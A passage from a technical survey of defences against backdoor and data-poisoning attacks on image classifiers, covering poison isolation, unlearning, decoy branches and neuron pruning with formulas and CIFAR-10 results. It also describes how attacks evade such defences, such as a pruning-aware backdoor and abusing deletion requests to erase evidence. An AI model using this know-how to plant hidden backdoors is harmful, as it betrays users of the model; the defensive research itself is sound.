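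RPP's measured detection rates do not depend on the certificate. On CIFAR-10, with the largest class twice the size of the others, RPP caught 87% of the poisoned examples in each of two adaptive attacks, Adaptive-Blend and a version with patches. Spectral signatures and activation clustering caught between 12% and 21%. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the others, RPP's rates fell to 69% and 66%.

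The poisoning rate does not appear in the certificate, but it matters to an attacker who wants to stay below the size limit, because weak triggers rarely work at low rates. On handwritten digits at a 0.3% rate, nine attacks with small triggers had ASRs between 14% and 36% when the classes were the same size. Lin and colleagues therefore raised the rate to 10% on CIFAR-10, which brought the ASR of a weak BadNets trigger above 90%. RPP still caught 99.7% of the poisoned examples when the classes were the same size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

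## Isolating and unlearning poisoned examples during training

When a filter misses some poisoned examples, the next network trained on the data still learns from them. A defender who controls the training run can instead let the network begin to learn the backdoor, identify some of the poisoned examples by how the network learns them, and then use those examples to remove the backdoor from the same network. Most methods of this kind need no clean defence set.

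### Early learning of the trigger

Networks tend to learn a trigger before they learn to recognise objects. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which measures how badly the network's output fits the label. The loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones under all nine attacks. Under six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data).

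One reason is that a trigger is a simpler cue than an airplane, which can appear in any position and against any background. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point to gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights to lower the loss on each example. Poisoned images have the same trigger and label, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction and add up. The gradients of clean images vary more and partly cancel.

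This argument also suggests why networks learn the backdoor faster at higher poisoning rates. Networks usually train on small batches, and a batch of 128 images contains about one poisoned image at a rate of 1% and about thirteen at 10%. When Li and colleagues ran the BadNets attack at 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on poisoned images fell faster at each higher rate.

How fast the loss on poisoned examples falls also depends on the type of trigger. It generally fell faster for attacks with a higher ASR, but took more than two epochs to fall for SIG and two attacks that optimise their images in the network's feature space. BadNets may not follow this pattern under ordinary training conditions. Li and colleagues turned off data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and covering of training images) because it weakens backdoors. Cropping or covering can entirely remove the small corner patch that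 BadNets uses, so augmentation could slow the learning of BadNets even though the attack is strong.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

A simple way to isolate poisoned examples is to train for a few epochs and pick out those with the lowest loss, but this also picks out many clean images that are easy to learn. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs were poisoned.

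Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the method of Li and colleagues, widens the gap by holding the loss near a floor γ during these early epochs. With ℓ as the ordinary loss on an example, the network minimises

$$L_{\text{isolate}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell(x,y)-\gamma)\cdot \ell(x,y)\big].$$

Training proceeds as usual while an image's loss is above the floor, γ. If the loss drops below γ, the sign of the training objective flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images falls slowly and stays near the floor, but Li and colleagues explain that the loss on poisoned images falls too fast for this correction to hold it there. With γ = 0.5, the 500 images with the lowest loss were all poisoned.

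Flooding, an existing remedy for overfitting that minimises |ℓ − γ| + γ, also isolated poisoned images about as well. The two formulas have the same gradient except where ℓ = γ, so they should give similar results.

After 20 epochs, ABL sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. It then trains for 60 epochs on the whole dataset, poison included, to restore clean accuracy. The network therefore has a working backdoor when the last 20 epochs begin. In those epochs it minimises

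$$L_{\text{unlearn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat D_c}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat D_b}\big[\ell(x,y)\big],$$

where D̂_b is the isolated set and D̂_c is everything else. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated examples, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

Against BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3.0%. Clean accuracy was 86.1%, slightly above the undefended model's 85.4%, but this comparison is biased in ABL's favour because ABL used data augmentation in its 60 middle epochs and the undefended model was trained without it.

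### Why a small isolated set can be enough

In that test, deleting the 500 isolated images and retraining from scratch left the ASR at 100%, because 4,500 poisoned images remained. Shuffling the labels of the isolated images did no better. Unlearning worked with the same 500 images because all the poisoned images rely on the same association between trigger and target label, so weakening it for some of them weakens it for the rest.

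The form of the loss helps as well. It takes a separate average over each set, so the 500 isolated images together count as much as the other 49,500. If the isolated set is a fraction q of the data and contains only poison, the poisoned fraction of the remaining data is

$$r=\frac{p-q}{1-q}.$$

With p = 10% and q = 1%, r is 9%. If every poisoned image is assumed to have the same effect, the push against the backdoor is then roughly eleven times as strong as the pull towards it. This ratio falls to about 2 at a poisoning rate of 50% and 1.4 at 70%.

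Li and colleagues tested ABL at all these rates on CIFAR-10, always isolating 1% of the data. The table gives the ASR after the defence, in per cent. Trojan is a patch attack whose trigger is designed to excite particular neurons, and Dynamic generates a different pattern for each image.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 10% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trojan | 3.2 | 3.8 | 16.1 | 29.3 |
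| Blended | 8.6 | 16.2 | 27.3 | 62.3 |
| Dynamic | 13.4 | 18.5 | 25.7 | 69.4 |

The undefended ASR was at least 97% for these attacks at 1%, and 100% at 10% and 50%. ABL becomes less effective as the rate rises, but it still removes most of the backdoor at rates where the older filters fail. It ranks the whole dataset by loss, so it doesn't need clean images to be the majority in the target class. When half of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, five in six images with the target label are poisoned. At that rate the model is of limited use with or without ABL, since its clean accuracy was 66% to 75% before ABL and 61% to 71% after.

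Low poisoning rates cause a different problem. At 0.1%, CIFAR-10 contains 50 poisoned images, so at least 450 of the 500 that ABL isolates are clean. Raising the loss on those clean images trains the network to misclassify ordinary pictures, and the same happens on a dataset with no poison. The damage can be large because the loss has no upper limit, so training continues to raise it even after the network misclassifies an image. When Li and colleagues raised the isolated fraction from 1% towards 20%, both the ASR and clean accuracy fell. They give no results for ABL at poisoning rates below 1%.

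### Progressive isolation

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, use ABL's ranking only as a starting point. Their method, PIPD, takes the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as a suspect seed and the 20% with the highest loss as a clean seed. It then looks for channels in the network that respond unusually strongly to the suspects. If f_i(x) is the response of channel i to image x, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that response over the clean seed, the channel's score is

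$$d_i=\max_{x\in \text{suspects}} f_i(x)-(\mu_i+3\sigma_i).$$

PIPD sums each image's responses in the highest-scoring channels and splits the whole dataset into two groups by this total. It then adds the group that looks clean to the clean seed, which improves the estimates of μ_i and σ_i, and repeats the process up to eight times.

Because PIPD takes the maximum over the suspects instead of their average, a few poisoned images can reveal the right channels even when most of the seed is clean. Chen and colleagues tested this at a 5% poisoning rate by mixing clean images into the suspect seed. With 80% of the seed clean, PIPD still found at least 99.7% of the poisoned images under each of five attacks and flagged at most 0.6% of clean images. That seed contained 100 poisoned images, the same number that the whole CIFAR-10 training set would contain at a 0.2% poisoning rate. PIPD may therefore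 work better than ABL at low poisoning rates, although a network trained at 0.2% would have learned the trigger less well than the one in this test.

At a poisoning rate of 20%, PIPD needed more than one round of isolation and retraining. The attack success rate was still 99.8% for BadNets and 98.7% for Blended after one round, but fell to 0.5% and 50.5% after two and below 1% for both after three. PIPD has no fixed quota for isolation, so the isolated group can grow with the number of poisoned examples.

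PIPD's unlearning step also does less damage to clean accuracy than ABL's. It raises the loss on an isolated image only while the network still predicts the poisoned label. When both methods started from the same isolated set, ABL's unlearning sharply lowered clean accuracy as the ASR fell, while PIPD's kept it high.

Chen and colleagues report that, in a Blended attack at a 5% poisoning rate, ABL flagged 88% of the poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. That is about 2,500 images in total, which matches the number actually poisoned and is five times as many as ABL usually isolates. A real defender would not know how many images were poisoned, and so would not know to isolate that many.

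### Training without the labels

Decoupling-based defence (DBD) tries to prevent the network from learning the backdoor. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, first discard every label and train the network's main body to give similar features to differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. Without labels, nothing connects the trigger to the target class, so a dog with a trigger patch gets features similar to those of other dogs.

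DBD then freezes these features and trains only a final classifier on the labelled data. A patched dog labelled "airplane" now looks like an ordinary labelling mistake and has a high loss, whereas ABL relies on poisoned examples having a low loss. DBD keeps the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss, removes the labels from the other half, and fine-tunes the whole network on both halves with a method that can also use unlabelled images.

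At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.0% for BadNets, 1.7% for Blended and 0.4% for WaNet, while clean accuracy fell by two to three percentage points. The label-free stage was essential. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary training and kept the other steps, the ASR returned to 98–100%.

"Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process" reports that DBD still prevents backdoors at a poisoning rate of 20%. At that rate, 10,000 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned, and DBD removes the labels from a fixed half of the set, or 25,000 images. Above 50%, some poisoned images would keep their labels even if the ranking were perfect. The drawback of always removing half is that at low rates nearly all the discarded labels are correct.

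DBD's success depends less on the poisoning rate than on whether the trigger survives the label-free stage. In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue found that images poisoned by the Dynamic attack can still form their own cluster after that stage, and that DBD then fails. When Chen and colleagues tested DBD against this attack, the half of the data that lost its labels contained only 21% of the poisoned images, compared with the 50% expected from a random split. The final ASR was still only 8.5%, perhaps because DBD repeats the split after every epoch of fine-tuning.

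Liu and colleagues also point out that the original tests of DBD put no triggers on images from the target class, and that DBD performs worse when an attacker does. If the target class is "airplane", a triggered image of an airplane has a correct label and probably a low loss, so it would tend to stay in the labelled half and teach the network the trigger.

### A harmless second backdoor

Liu and colleagues proposed the non-adversarial backdoor (NAB), a defence that leaves the attacker's backdoor in place and plants a second one to override it. NAB starts with a set of suspect images from any detector, such as ABL's isolation stage. It estimates each image's true class using either a classifier trained on a small trusted set or features learned without labels. If the estimate differs from the given label, NAB stamps a small black square on the image and relabels it with the estimate.

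The network then trains on this data normally. It learns to classify images with only the trigger as "airplane", but images with both the trigger and the stamp as their real class. When the model is in use, the defender stamps every input. The stamp suppresses the attacker's backdoor on triggered images and has little effect on clean ones. The backdoor remains in the model and still works if the stamp is left off.

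The CIFAR-10 experiments varied the poisoning rate and the fraction of the data the detector flags. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the defence, as a percentage.

| Attack | Fraction flagged | 1% poisoned | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 1.0 | 8.8 | 62.0 | 78.7 |
| BadNets | 5% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| BadNets | 10% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dynamic | 1% | 1.1 | 29.0 | 53.7 | 82.2 |
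| Dynamic | 5% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Dynamic | 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For NAB, flagging 1% of the data is enough at a poisoning rate of 1% but not at 10%. ABL succeeded against BadNets at 10% with an isolated set of the same size. A likely reason is that ABL's loss gives its 500 isolated images as much weight as all the others combined, while NAB counts each stamped image once. The number of stamped images also seems to matter, as well as the share of the poison they cover. Flagging 5% of the data at a poisoning rate of 20% covers at most a quarter of the poison, yet it works much better than flagging 1% at a rate of 5%, which covers at most a fifth.

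Flagging too many examples is less harmful. With 10% flagged and only 1% poisoned, at least nine in ten suspects are clean, and clean accuracy fell by 3.3 points for BadNets and 4.1 for Dynamic. The loss is limited because NAB relabels each suspect with an estimate of its true class, which does little harm to a clean image if the estimate is good. Liu and colleagues flag 5% by default, which worked at every poisoning rate in the table.

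### Decoy shortcuts

Before training, Zhu and colleagues add a small side branch that runs from the input straight to the classifier, parallel to the main network. Because a trigger is a simple cue, the shallow branch learns it first. After training, the defender deletes the branch, which removes the backdoor. This method doesn't require choosing a quota.

Left alone, the main network would eventually learn the trigger too. The method therefore adds penalties that push the two branches towards different features and different predictions, and that keep the side branch on the course it took in earlier epochs. It also changes the weight of each branch from image to image. If E_o and E_h are the entropies of the main and side branches' predictions, which measure how uncertain they are, the main branch gets the weight

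$$w_o=\frac{E_o}{E_o+E_h}.$$

The less certain branch thus has more influence on the combined prediction, so the main network can learn easy clean images that the side branch learned early.

Zhu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 1% to 50% on CIFAR-10, and the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero in most cases. For clean-label attacks, these rates are percentages of the target class, not the whole dataset. The poisoning rate affected clean accuracy more than it affected the ASR. At 1%, clean accuracy was somewhat lower for BadNets and Blended, because the weaker trigger was harder to distinguish from easy clean patterns and the side branch kept some of those patterns. A higher rate helps the branch capture the trigger quickly. In a separate test on ImageNet with a large vision transformer, the ASR after the defence was 1.3% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 0.1% at 10%.

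Clean accuracy dropped at poisoning rates above 30% for WaNet and above 40% for Dynamic. Zhu and colleagues explain that both attacks also add triggers to correctly labelled images, which make up another 20% of the data for WaNet and 10% for Dynamic. At a nominal poisoning rate of 50%, this leaves only 30% of the images free of triggers for WaNet and 40% for Dynamic. The defence may not account for the whole drop, since Min and colleagues found that WaNet lowered clean accuracy at a 30% rate even without a defence.

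The method's sensitivity to the size of the side branch is a more serious weakness. When the branch had the standard two blocks of layers, the ASR was 1.3% for WaNet and 1.1% for Dynamic. With one block it was 82% and 86%, and with three it was 80% and 65%. Zhu and colleagues give a rule for matching the branch to the main network, and it worked on several architectures. But a defender who chose the wrong size would still see normal clean accuracy, and would have no triggered images to reveal the failure.

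### Forgetting poisoned examples that are already known

All these methods must first find the poisoned examples. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the attacker, who already knows which examples are poisoned, wants the backdoor removed. The attacker poisons a model, exploits the backdoor, and then hides the evidence by asking the model's owner to delete some of the poisoned examples, as privacy law allows. The owner uses an approximate unlearning method, which adjusts the existing weights to reduce the influence of the deleted data, instead of retraining from scratch.

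The attack is clean-label, and its trigger is optimised to work before the deletion and stop working afterwards. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent.

| Poisoning rate | ASR before unlearning | ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69.7 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 72.0 | 7.6 |
| 2% | 84.4 | 12.2 |
| 3% | 89.9 | 13.0 |
| 5% | 98.4 | 25.1 |

Song and colleagues conclude that a higher poisoning rate makes the backdoor harder to unlearn. The backdoor was also stronger to begin with at higher rates, but this does not explain the whole trend, because the share of the original attack success rate (ASR) that remained after unlearning also rose, from about 8% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to about 26% at 5%.

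The share of the poison deleted probably accounts for much of the rest. The standard procedure deletes 250 images, which is all the poison at a rate of 0.5% but only a tenth of it at 5%. If the experiment used the same number at every rate, it changed both the poisoning rate and the share deleted, so it can't show that a higher rate would make unlearning harder for someone who deletes all the poison. ABL's results have the same pattern for a similar reason. Its isolated set stays at 1% of the data while the poison outside it grows.

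If a defender has identified only some of the poisoned examples, the same amount of unlearning is therefore likely to leave more of the backdoor in place at higher poisoning rates. The figures may be optimistic for ordinary attacks, whose triggers are not designed to be unlearned. COMBAT, a clean-label attack without such a trigger, still had an ASR of 46% after the same procedure at a 5% poisoning rate. More aggressive unlearning reduced the ASR to 18%, but clean accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. A defender who knows every poisoned example and still has the training data can avoid this trade-off by deleting those examples and retraining from scratch, at any poisoning rate that leaves enough clean data.

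## Pruning and masking the neurons that carry the backdoor

A defender who has only the trained network cannot filter its training data or unlearn its poisoned examples. But the backdoor must be somewhere in the weights, and if a few neurons carry most of it, the defender can remove those and keep the rest. In an image network, "neuron" here usually means a channel, the output of one filter that the network slides across the picture. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 such neurons.

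Pruning defences build on a finding by Gu and colleagues that triggered images activated neurons that clean images left almost inactive. A backdoor neuron is one whose removal lowers the attack success rate (ASR) much more than clean accuracy, and pruning relies on the hypothesis that most backdoored networks contain a small set of them. The hypothesis would be false if every set of neurons large enough to disable the backdoor was also important for clean accuracy, for instance because the same channels respond to the trigger and to ordinary features such as wings. Even if the hypothesis is true, pruning can fail because the defender has no triggered images and may identify the wrong neurons using indirect signs. A failed defence does not by itself show which of these is the reason.

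### Neurons that stay silent on clean images

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, treated low activation on clean images as a sign that a neuron carries the backdoor. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. Pruning stops when clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, 4% in their tests.

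Pruning had three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) stay the same. Next come neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the ASR collapses while clean accuracy holds. After that, pruning removes neurons that the network uses to classify clean images. Pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to 0% on a face-recognition network, from 77% to 13% on a network that recognises spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% on a road-sign detector.

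These results support the hypothesis only weakly. The ASR did not collapse until pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, because most silent neurons are unrelated to the backdoor. The experiment shows that removing a large amount of a network's spare capacity can also remove its backdoor, but not that a few neurons carry it.

Liu and colleagues also built an attack that defeats this kind of pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its silent neurons, and trains the rest on poisoned data, which forces clean and triggered images to share neurons. The attacker then puts the pruned neurons back with lower biases, which keep them silent. A defender who prunes by activation removes only these restored neurons. On the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR dropped. A backdoor therefore doesn't need its own neurons, because it can work by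 activating shared neurons more strongly or by suppressing them. But the attack requires control over training, so a contributor who only supplies data cannot carry it out.

The full method adds fine-tuning on clean data after pruning. The reasoning is that clean images produce no gradient for neurons they do not activate, so fine-tuning alone should remove a backdoor that shares neurons with the clean task but leave an ordinary one intact. This roughly held on the speech network, where fine-tuning alone left an ordinary attack with an ASR of 43.5% and pruning first reduced it to 2%. On the face network, however, fine-tuning alone reduced the ordinary attack's ASR from 100% to 0%, which should not have happened if clean faces did not activate the backdoor neurons.

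All three tests used heavy poisoning, so they don't show how well fine-pruning works at low rates. The attacker altered the photographs of 180 of the 1,283 people in the face dataset (14%), added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones (9%), and added a poisoned copy of every road-sign image (50%). Fine-pruning has done poorly in later comparisons at high rates. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested it against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 at rates of 8% or 10%, and the average ASR after fine-pruning was 56%.

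### Sensitivity computed from the weights alone

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) needs no data at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) applies the idea to each channel separately. If f_k(x) is the response of channel k to image x, its constant L_k is the smallest number for which

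$$|f_k(x)-f_k(x')|\le L_k\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of images. The defender computes an upper bound on L_k from the network's weights and prunes the channels where it is high.

The reason for doing so is that a trigger δ changes the response of channel k by at most L_k‖δ‖, so a channel that reacts strongly to a small trigger must have a large constant. However, a channel with a large constant may instead be sensitive to changes unrelated to the trigger. The argument is also weaker for triggers that cover the whole picture, since a large ‖δ‖ can produce a strong reaction in a channel with an ordinary constant. But in the paper's measurements, a channel's constant correlated strongly with how much the trigger changed its activity.

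How well CLP works depends heavily on the network. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, applied it to BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate. The ASR afterwards was 9% on ResNet-18 but 77.5% on PreAct-ResNet18, a variant with its layers in a different order. A likely reason is that CLP computes its bound only where a normalisation layer directly follows a convolution, so the layer order determines which channels it can assess.

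### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for backdoor neurons by disturbing the network instead of its input. They multiplied each neuron's weights w by 1 + δ and its bias b by 1 + ξ, and chose the disturbances to do as much damage as possible on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

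Here L is the loss on the clean defence set, n is the number of neurons, ε limits the size of each disturbance, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same number.

Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit. They put most of their misclassified images in the target class, even though none of the images had a trigger, while the disturbed clean network put many images in class 3, which had no special role. Wu and Wang explain that a backdoor neuron's output is close to zero on clean images, but scaling up its weights and bias can activate it, and the network then behaves as if the trigger were present.

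Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) turns this into a defence by giving each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and solving

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second rewards accuracy while an adversary perturbs the neurons. With the standard setting of ε = 0.4, the adversary can scale an unmasked neuron's weights up to 1.4 times their original size, but only up to 0.4 times if the mask is 0. Lowering a neuron's mask therefore removes most of the adversary's ability to amplify it, which is worthwhile if the neuron is dangerous when amplified and contributes little to clean accuracy.

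The algorithm starts with every mask at 1. Each step takes a batch of clean images, draws random disturbances, moves them by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and clips them to the allowed range. It then updates the masks with one gradient step. After 2,000 steps, the defender prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and keeps the others at full strength, with no fine-tuning. In networks with normalisation layers, which would cancel a change of scale, ANP disturbs and masks the parameters of those layers instead. Because ANP learns only a few thousand masks, a small clean defence set can be enough.

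With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, ANP lowered the ASR to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the label-consistent attack. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. Without the adversary, masks trained on the clean loss alone never came close to zero, and the ASR stayed high. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning just two neurons in the second convolutional layer lowered the ASR to 0.4% at 99% clean accuracy. This is much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the fine-pruning results, although pruning 150 neurons in the same network's fully connected layer worked less well and reduced accuracy more.

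Sensitivity is an imperfect sign of a backdoor neuron. The clean network also had sensitive neurons, though they were less sensitive, and a stronger adversary makes more neurons look suspicious. Against the Blended attack, ANP with one adversarial step pruned 233 neurons and left an ASR of 0.5%, while ten steps pruned 296 and left an ASR of 31%. Wu and Wang conclude that when too many neurons look suspicious, the method can no longer pick out the ones that carry the backdoor.

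### Adversarial weight masking

A closely related method disturbs the image instead of the neurons. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022), the defender searches for a pattern that would act as a trigger and then lowers the weights that respond to it. In outline, the objective is

$$\min_{m}\Big[L\big(f(x;\,m\odot w),\,y\big)+\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\tau}L\big(f(x+\Delta;\,m\odot w),\,y\big)\Big],$$

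where Δ is the pattern, τ limits its size, and the masks m apply to weights. The masks are soft, meaning that adversarial weight masking (AWM) can weaken a weight without removing it. This suits a network in which a channel serves both tasks, because the defender doesn't have to keep or discard it whole.

AWM is meant for very small clean defence sets. It needs at least one clean image per class, but it works with just one, whereas the earlier methods do not. It also depends less on the structure of the network than neuron pruning does. Its design does not address low poisoning rates, which are a separate problem from having few clean images.

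### Reconstructive neuron pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues took a less direct approach, called reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP). It deliberately damages the network's ordinary abilities, rebuilds them with limited means, and identifies which filters are discarded in the process. The method has three stages.

1. Unlearning. The defender raises the loss on the clean defence set D by adjusting every weight in the network, and stops when clean accuracy on that set is down to guessing, 10% on CIFAR-10:

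$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\,L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big).$$

2. Recovery. The defender freezes the damaged weights θ̂ and gives each filter a mask, starting at 1. Training then adjusts only the masks, to bring the loss on the same images back down:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\,L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),y\big).$$

3. Pruning. The defender returns to the original network and removes the filters whose masks ended up lowest.

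The method depends on the two training stages working at different levels of detail. If recovery could also adjust single weights, it would reverse the damage without revealing which filters carry the backdoor. Because a mask can only turn down whole filters, recovery turns down those that most interfere with classifying clean images. Li and colleagues describe these as backdoor filters that recovery tries to reuse for the clean task.

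Experiments confirm that both unlearning and recovery are necessary. Recovery without unlearning left the BadNets backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%. Pruning straight after unlearning, without recovery, removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy was 40.5%. Recovering weight by weight hardly affected the backdoor's features.

At poisoning rates of 8% or 10%, with 500 clean images, RNP left an average ASR of 5.0% over the twelve attacks, compared with 14.3% for ANP. The largest difference came from the feature-collision attack, which optimises poisoned images so that their features resemble those of clean ones. ANP pruned 199 neurons and still left an ASR of 74.8%, with clean accuracy down to 82.0%, while RNP pruned 155 and left an ASR of 1.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack pushes the backdoor into the same neurons as the clean features, where adversarial disturbance cannot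 separate the two. Both methods also had trouble on EfficientNet, a compact network with little spare capacity. RNP removed the BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy fell from 77% to 66%, and with ANP it fell to 34%.

Unusually, RNP can perform worse with a larger clean defence set. When the set grew from 500 to 5,000 images, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% under some attacks, probably because more thorough unlearning leads the method to prune useful filters.

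### Choosing how much to prune

Every method that learns a mask also needs a threshold below which it prunes a neuron. Li and colleagues report results at several thresholds for BadNets on ResNet-18, at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Mask threshold | Neurons pruned | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 93.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100 | 93.4 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81 | 92.8 |
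| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2 | 92.2 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0 | 91.2 |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0 | 86.9 |

At a threshold of 0.7, pruning 41 of the 4,810 neurons (under 1%) lowers the ASR from 100% to 0.2% and clean accuracy by 1.2 points. This strongly supports the hypothesis. Most of the drop in ASR comes between 23 and 41 pruned neurons, so the backdoor still works fairly well after losing about half its neurons, then fails quickly as more are pruned.

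The defender sees only the last column. If they accepted a drop in clean accuracy of at most two points, they would choose 0.7 of the thresholds listed, which removes the backdoor. If they accepted only one point, they would stop at 0.65, where the ASR is still 81%, and they could not tell this from clean accuracy. Li and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7, but the lower half of that range would have left this backdoor intact.

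The right number of neurons to prune also varies with the attack. RNP pruned 28 for Blended, 92 for WaNet and 155 for feature collision. A quota that is right for one attack can therefore be much too small for another at the same poisoning rate.

### Scoring neurons by how much unlearning changes them

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, kept RNP's first stage but used it differently. They unlearned the same backdoored network twice, once on clean images and once on triggered ones, and found that the neurons whose weights changed most in one case tended to change most in the other. A defender can only do the clean version, but the correlation makes it a guide to the other. For a neuron k with weights indexed by i, the score is the total change

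$$\text{NWC}_k=\sum_i\big|\hat\theta_{k,i}-\theta_{k,i}\big| ,$$

where θ is the original network and θ̂ the unlearned one.

This contradicts the reasoning behind RNP. Li and colleagues expected unlearning on clean images to change mainly the clean neurons, so without a recovery stage, one should prune the neurons that change least. Lin and colleagues instead prune those that change most. They compared several rankings of neurons with a reference ranking based on how much each neuron's activity changes when the trigger is added. The ranking by weight change agreed with the reference better than rankings based on clean activation, channel sensitivity, or the masks of ANP and RNP.

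This result fits Li and colleagues' own observation that, after unlearning, the network assigned nearly all clean images to the target class. Training that raises the loss makes the network misclassify images, and the easiest way for a backdoored network to do that is probably through the backdoor. If so, unlearning strengthens the backdoor neurons until they overpower the clean features, which is close to what Lin and colleagues saw when they measured activations. ANP's adversarial perturbations exploit the same tendency when they cause the network to assign clean images to the target class.

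Their defence, two-stage backdoor defence (TSBD), selects the 15% of neurons with the highest scores. Of all the weights in these neurons, it zeroes the 70% that changed most and keeps the rest. Against BadNets, zeroing entire neurons until the ASR was almost nil left a clean accuracy of 69.5%, while zeroing selected weights left 80.9%, which suggests that many of these neurons also contributed to accuracy on clean data.

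Fine-tuning on clean data then repairs the network, but it can also revive the backdoor. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR of Blended rose from zero to 6.4%. TSBD adds a penalty on the size of the gradient,

$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|_2 ,$$

because neurons in backdoored networks had larger gradients than those in clean ones. With the penalty the ASR was 2.6%, at about the same clean accuracy.

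A second method from the same group, optimal transport-based backdoor repairing (OTBR), needs no clean data. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* replaces the clean images with random noise and random labels. For the first few steps, unlearning on noise lowers both clean accuracy and the ASR. With more steps, it leaves clean accuracy low and the ASR high, as unlearning on clean images does, and the weight changes again indicate which neurons carry the backdoor. The defender prunes the 5% of neurons whose weights changed most.

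Without clean data there can be no fine-tuning to repair the damage, which is often severe. After pruning, clean accuracy was 85% for BadNets but 41% for SSBA. OTBR therefore blends the pruned network with the original backdoored one. Simple averaging brings the backdoor back, with an ASR of 81% for BadNets, so the method first rearranges the pruned network's weights. For each layer it finds the cheapest plan T for moving weight from the surviving neurons i to the positions j in the original network:

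$$\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j T_{ij}=\frac1{n'},\qquad \sum_i T_{ij}=\frac{\text{NWC}_j}{\sum_k \text{NWC}_k}.$$

The cost C_ij is the squared distance between the weights of the two neurons, and n′ is the number of neurons in the pruned layer. The last condition sends the most material to the positions with the highest scores, where the backdoor was. Averaging the result with the original network dilutes the backdoor with weights from similar clean neurons. This gave an ASR of 1.1% and clean accuracy of 90.1% for BadNets, and an ASR of 9.5% and clean accuracy of 85.3% for SSBA.

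### What happens at low poisoning rates

Most of these results come from networks with about 10% of their training data poisoned. Li and colleagues also tested ANP and RNP against BadNets on CIFAR-10 at lower rates, always with 500 clean images. They label the lowest rate 0.05% but list 250 poisoned images, which is 0.5% of the 50,000 training images. The count is probably right, since the undefended ASR of 99% agrees with what Min and colleagues measured at 0.5%. Each cell below gives the ASR, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

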